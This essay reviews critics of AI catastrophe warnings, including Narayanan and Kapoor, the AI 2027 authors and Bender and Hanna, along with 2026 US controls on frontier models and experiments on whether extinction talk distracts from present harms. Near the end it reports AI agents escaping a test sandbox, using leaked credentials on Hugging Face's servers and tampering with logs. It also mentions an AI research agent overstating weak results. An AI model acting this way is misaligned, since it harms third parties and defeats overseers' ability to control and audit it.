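### Their claim is not about the forecasters' reputations

These arguments are all about how governments respond to the warnings. Narayanan and Kapoor don't argue that people who warn of imminent AGI will lose credibility if it doesn't arrive when predicted. Their point about legitimacy comes closest, but it is about the risk that the public will lose trust in the state.

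They didn't make the credibility claim in 2023 either, when more than a thousand people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Their reply on AI Snake Oil, *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, contains the other three claims. They called the letter "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates a product's powers and so flatters its makers. They said worries from science fiction had diverted resources from present dangers, such as chatbots that leak users' data. They also predicted that companies would lock down their models even more, making it harder for outsiders to find flaws. Narayanan went further in a tweet quoted by Techdirt, where he said people had "strategically deployed" valid long-term concerns to draw attention away from present harms.

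The AI Futures Project disputes the claim about resources. By its count, papers on problems such as bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at the main AI conferences. This is evidence against the idea that researchers have abandoned present harms, though it doesn't measure what ministers or newspapers focus on.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) praised the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo rather than predicting disgrace for forecasters like him. They wrote that his 2021 predictions about the technology had been "eerily accurate", although his predictions about its social effects had mostly been in the wrong direction.

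### The AI 2027 team's replies on policy

The AI Futures Project called the attack on nonproliferation a straw man. Its members don't want to ban open models while leaving companies alone, and they know of almost nobody who does. They say most real proposals restrict large companies or would bind countries by treaty. Such rules would reduce both the power of the biggest companies and the risk of misaligned AI, and would help open developers compete. If they are right, the dilemma is much narrower than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, though it still applies to licences that only rich companies can afford.

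The team also doubted that spreading AI widely helps a government respond to shocks. They asked whether it would be easier to tighten sanctions on terrorists in a world with a few large banks or one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The comparison works for enforcing rules, but it doesn't answer the worry about a single point of failure, since a few large banks can also bring down an economy.

The team's best reply is that Narayanan and Kapoor apply their standards inconsistently. They dismiss probabilities of AI catastrophe as ungrounded, yet they want governments to act on the erosion of social trust, which has no precise model either. They treat the risk of nuclear war as better grounded, but skilled forecasters have disagreed by a factor of ten about the yearly risk of dying in one. Many reasonable people reject some laws against discrimination, so the test of legitimacy would also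 rule out measures that Narayanan and Kapoor might support. The team argued that uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as if it were absent. In early 2020, some commentators called a coronavirus pandemic too speculative to prepare for.

Even so, they described Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies".

### What the two sides agreed on

In July 2025, members of both teams attended a workshop meant to find their strongest disagreements about the near future, but they found none. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then brought them together to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published that November.

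They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper. They also agreed that if anyone built and deployed strong AGI within the decade, the result would not be normal at all.

| | Narayanan and Kapoor | The AI 2027 authors |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI before 2029 | No, and not soon afterwards | Probably not, but only just; medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 |
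| AI beats experts on most current benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Possible, but would not show that AI can do the jobs | Possible, and some of the tests are important evidence about automating AI research |
| AI still fails at simple chores, such as booking a flight, in 2029 | Would not be surprising, and may last much longer | Would not be surprising, but probably fixed within ten years |
| The longer run | Gradual change, with people better at many jobs for at least 50 years | Rapid acceleration once AI automates AI research |

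On policy, they agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that AI systems shouldn't control anything critical, such as nuclear weapons. They wanted independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more expertise in government. They also thought it dangerous for a company to automate its own research in secret. People can hold all these positions without agreeing on when AGI will come, so this is good evidence that a warning about superintelligence need not lead to the policies Narayanan and Kapoor fear.

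The joint forecasts now look less accurate. Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but by autumn 2026 it was proving famous open conjectures. The AI 2027 authors have also brought their dates forward so far that they may no longer accept the first row of the table.

### Self-improving AI and the rejected papers

Narayanan and Kapoor have become more careful about recursive self-improvement. In September 2025 they wrote that their account would hold even if AI learned to improve itself. In his July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the account was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, made the future unlike the past. He told the audience "We're not AI skeptics," but he still thought no laboratory achievement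 would suddenly put everyone out of work.

In November 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani started the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), a non-profit research group, partly to measure progress towards AI self-improvement. In the announcement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) complained that many AI chief executives expect superintelligence to remove every social obstacle. They added that some of the industry's strongest critics share this determinism and so concentrate on slowing the technology down.

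Their main evidence that AI can't yet do research by itself is an experiment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave an AI agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing credits to answer each question and write a paper. The agent had full access to the web, but the original findings weren't online for it to copy. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would a conference submission.

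They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help and had proposed ideas close to the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half their budget for model use unspent. AI reviewers spotted many of the faults during the work, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures appeared.

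Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Newer models have come out since.

The result is compatible with METR's estimate that AI has helped double the pace of progress at Anthropic. Agents can save researchers a great deal of time by handling the engineering, while people still choose the questions and notice when an approach has failed. The result is evidence against full automation of research by mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about 2027.

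### The American controls of 2026

The United States has since adopted something close to the policy Narayanan and Kapoor warned against. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

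Ten days later the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two most advanced models, and the company withdrew them from everyone until 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system.

Fear of superintelligence doesn't appear to have caused Trump's executive order on frontier AI or the June directive on Anthropic's models. According to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, a classified test of "advanced cyber capabilities" is to determine which models the order's framework covers. A House Republican Policy Committee summary (2026) describes the danger as models that can find unknown software flaws and exploit them with little human help. Just Security's *Legal Considerations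 Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the directive concerned reported ways of getting around the models' safeguards.

Adam Conner raised another possible motive in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The administration had been fighting Anthropic since February, and he thought its record of punishing opponents gave people little reason to trust it. He acknowledged that restricting Mythos may still have been legitimate.

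Officials were reacting to what an existing model could do. They turned to nonproliferation because of cybersecurity risks, which are ordinary risks in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, so governments may adopt such policies even if nobody warns them about AGI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's fear of central control looks better founded. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) reported that officials had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models early, whereas developers used to decide this themselves. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases. Conner pointed out that a president could secretly give his own party a new model before an election and withhold it from the other.

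Their prediction about market concentration has been less accurate so far. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that the framework exempts downloadable American models and will mostly affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This is closer to what the AI Futures Project expected, which was that the burden would fall on the largest companies. It is unknown whether the controls have made the country easier or harder to attack, and it is difficult to find out because the administration has refused to publish the framework.

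### Does "normal" concede too much?

Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, objects to Narayanan and Kapoor from the opposite side. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) accepted that they chose the phrase "normal technology" to resist talk of imminent superintelligence, but she thought it still implied that technology moves inevitably towards progress and people have to adapt. Drawing on the historian David Noble, she argued that corporate and military interests shape what engineers build, so the important questions are about power.

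This is partly unfair, because Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject the idea that technology determines its own course, and concentrated power is one of their main worries. But she is right that they want AI to spread. They agreed with the AI 2027 authors that its spread through the economy is generally good, and Kapoor and colleagues cited resistance to self-driving cars as an example of people standing in the way of progress. Their work offers much more to a town that wants to use AI safely than to one that would rather not have it.

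## Bender and Hanna: predictions of doom are another form of AI hype

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna object to the word "AI". In *The AI Con*, they call artificial intelligence "a con" and say that predictions that it will kill everyone are part of the sales pitch. The book came out in May 2025, a month after AI 2027, but they wrote its preface in late 2024 and were answering talk of extinction in general, not that scenario.

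Bender and Hanna open the book with a United States Senate meeting in late 2023, where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked researchers, executives and campaigners for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to AI wiping out humanity. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna call the number a fantasy and the language "a ruse" that leaves people awed by the technology and too distracted to notice what it already does. They would rather talk about people like Robert Williams. Detroit police arrested him in front of his two young daughters in January 2020 because software had matched his driving-licence photo to a video of someone else committing a theft.

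### "AI" as a marketing term

Bender and Hanna argue that "AI" doesn't name one kind of technology. Sellers apply the term to programs that decide who gets bail or benefits, classify images, recommend films, translate, or generate text and pictures. These products are alike in that somebody profits if buyers think they resemble a human mind. Calculators are far better than people at arithmetic, but nobody sells them as AI.

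The label lets a weak product gain credibility from an impressive one, and chatbots are the most impressive. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) attributes this to how people understand language. They imagine what a sentence's writer was trying to convey, even when nobody wrote it. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a simple program that turned its users' statements into questions, as some psychotherapists do. His secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Bender thinks today's chatbots rely on the same "parlor trick", and that it has attracted huge investment despite little evidence that the products are reliable.

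Bender and Hanna say that the hype also hides the technology's harm to other people. Bender cites an estimate that about 80% of the effort of making a machine-learning product goes into data work, such as labelling images. Companies usually pay very little for this work. After ChatGPT appeared, translators lost commissions and got offers to correct machine translations for less money. In an interview with Justin Hendrix, *Taking on the AI Con* (2025), Hanna said that AI won't take your job but will make it "shittier". Bender called the hope that bigger data centres will solve climate change "magical thinking", because the obstacles are political and no amount of calculation will remove them.

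### Boosters and doomers

Bender and Hanna call people who promise that AI will bring abundance "boosters" and people who warn of catastrophe "doomers". In *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, a KQED podcast episode from autumn 2025, Bender called them "two sides of the same coin", though newspapers usually present them as opposites. She said both groups believe that AI is imminent and inevitable, and disagree only about whether it will solve all our problems or kill us. Saying that a product could kill everyone implies that it is very powerful, which is what its makers want buyers to think.

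The two groups agree about AI's power without being on the same side, just as supporters and opponents of nuclear weapons agree that the bombs work. Bender is also wrong that everyone who warns of catastrophe thinks AI is inevitable. The 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause, and in Daniel Kokotajlo's second scenario, governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Gary Marcus made the more careful complaint that a story like AI 2027 can make superintelligence *seem* inevitable, whether or not that is the intent.

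On the podcast, Hanna cited AI 2027 as an example of how far the two groups overlap, saying that its lead author, Kokotajlo, "works at OpenAI". He had already quit the company in protest, so the example counts against her claim. Better examples would have been Jared Kaplan, who attended Schumer's forum and co-founded Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger, who was working at Anthropic when he backed Jacob Coxon's warning.

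### From "criti-hype" to the pause letter

The argument is older than the book. According to Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in 2021. Narayanan and Kapoor used it against the pause letter. Belshaw connects the term to Mark Zuckerberg's pitch to investors that Meta is astonishingly good at making people buy things. A critic who warns that Meta can control minds is repeating that pitch. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied Vinsel's idea to AI.

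Bender had a personal reason to object to the pause letter, which cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", her 2021 paper with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The paper described language models as systems that string together likely words without understanding them. Within days, the four published a reply, which was quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. In the summary of DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they attribute AI's harms to "the acts of people and corporations" and ask regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign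 citing their research*, that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

Two months later, hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hanna and Bender answered in Scientific American that the real threat was wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*, Dylan Baker, an engineer at Hanna's institute, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Baker accused the signatories of marketing as well as distraction, and the two charges need different evidence.

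### Testing whether talk of extinction distracts people

The best test of the distraction claim is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

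Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ between groups in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

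If the distraction claim is right, people who have just read about extinction should care less about immediate harms. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines. The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines did nothing, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested dozens of hypotheses, some of which would look true by luck.

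| What participants rated | Study | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | 1 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
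| | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction but mostly had no measurable effect on their worries about immediate harms. Even after reading them, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

One result favours Bender and Hanna. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Perhaps reading about extinction makes harms such as biased software seem less serious. But the effect disappeared in Study 3, which deserves more weight because it had more participants and asked each of them about every harm instead of one chosen at random.

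Some readers drew too strong a conclusion from the study. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

### Front pages, grants and lawmakers' time

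Survey respondents can worry about every risk at once, but front-page space, research budgets and senators' time for AI are limited. An experiment with five headlines and a questionnaire can't measure how institutions divide their attention, or how years of such headlines affect readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on humanlike descriptions of AI, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on public agendas, funding and regulation.

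Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked for signs of distraction in politics and found few. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They also cite evidence that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown while talk of extinction was increasing. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.)

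These examples show that lawmakers can deal with both kinds of risk, but they don't show how much more lawmakers would have done about bias if nobody had mentioned extinction. Attention to AI as a whole was growing quickly, so both subjects could gain attention even if one was taking some from the other. Schumer's p(doom) question is also weak evidence, because he asked it at the eighth of nine forums, after earlier ones on work, elections, privacy and copyright.

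### If doom sells AI, companies should like safety laws

The bill Newsom vetoed, SB 1047, would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then gave it cautious support. If fear of catastrophe were simply good advertising, more of these companies should have welcomed a law that treated their products as potentially catastrophic.

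Swoboda and colleagues add that executives in dangerous industries have usually played down the danger, as tobacco and energy companies did. They also cite a 2024 complaint in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company's agreements with staff kept them from telling regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted to advertise its product's dangers would have little reason to keep staff from reporting them.

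The lobbying doesn't settle the matter, because a company may benefit from a frightening reputation and still oppose legal duties. Sam Altman signed the extinction statement in 2023, around the time he suggested that European regulation might force OpenAI to leave Europe. Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever Receding Horizon of the Future* pointed out that those rules dealt with present concerns such as copyright, privacy and policing. Unlike warning of a distant danger, complying with the rules would have cost OpenAI money. Still, the opposition to SB 1047 counts against the theory that companies want to frighten people into passing laws.

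The marketing charge also conflates promising AGI with warning that it may kill people. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that constantly claiming AGI is nearly here is central to companies' pitch to investors. That is plausible, but a company can make that claim without the warning. Bender and Hanna need the warning itself to help sales, and they offer no example of a sale or investment that depended on it.

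The charge was still popular in late 2026. Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, described AI doom as a story the industry had imposed. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, were more cautious. They thought Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei might have had selfish reasons for backing calls to slow AI down, but that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. A selfish motive is a good reason to check a warning, but the warning may still be true.

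### Does the technology work?

Bender and Hanna also claim that much of what companies sell as AI doesn't work as promised. Whether a product works is a separate question from who profits from it. A translation program that works well may be worse for translators than one that works badly, and accurate face recognition gives the police more power than the faulty kind that got Williams arrested.

Bender and Hanna approve of some uses of machine learning, such as spell-checkers and software that shows radiologists which parts of a scan need a closer look. Their main target is the language model, which they call a "synthetic text extruding machine". Hanna told Hendrix about a Danish survey of 25,000 workers that had found almost no gain in productivity. She also described Microsoft's Copilot trying to fix a bug by adding a check for the error instead of removing its cause. In her January 2026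 encyclopedia article, Bender argues that companies infer abilities such as reasoning from scores on limited tests, when their systems only model which words tend to follow which.

That was a reasonable suspicion about test scores, but it doesn't explain how AI systems proved famous open conjectures later in the year, because there were no published proofs to imitate. The parlour trick doesn't explain it either, since a computer can check a formal proof and the result doesn't depend on a reader imagining a mind behind the text. Bender could reply that producing a proof doesn't require understanding it. That may be so, but mathematicians now have proofs they wanted, and it is hard to call that a con.

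If machines could only imitate text, the idea of them escaping human control would be science fiction, and Bender and Hanna could dismiss p(doom) without discussing it further. But machines can now do original research, so the dismissal needs other support, such as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that people will stay in control as AI spreads.

Their point about the label "AI" has become more useful. A police force can't judge whether its face-recognition software works from an AI system's success in mathematics. Yet a company selling software to detect benefit fraud can call its product "AI" and take advantage of mathematicians' amazement at a different system.

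### Rogue machines and responsible companies

Amber Sinha, a contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, updated the argument in September 2026. That month, President Trump told the United Nations that AI should be renamed "super intelligence" and that whoever won it would win. Coxon's warning also appeared that month. In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) wrote that the panic over rogue machines was "matched only by the utopian hype" and blamed both on misleading metaphors.

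One of Sinha's examples is "hallucination", the usual word for a chatbot's invented facts. The word suggests that the system normally perceives the truth and has briefly failed to. According to Sinha, a language model predicts plausible text in the same way whether the result is true or false.

Sinha made a similar complaint about the coverage of a security incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. During a test, OpenAI's agents got past the barriers meant to contain them, used leaked credentials to reach Hugging Face's servers and tampered with the logs. Reporters wrote of "rogue agency" and "sandbox breakouts", as if the programs were escaped prisoners.

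Plainer language would make it easier to see that OpenAI was responsible for what its software did. But the incident is just as worrying without the metaphors. Software that a company was testing entered another company's computers and altered the records. People can worry about what a more capable version might do without believing that the software has a mind.
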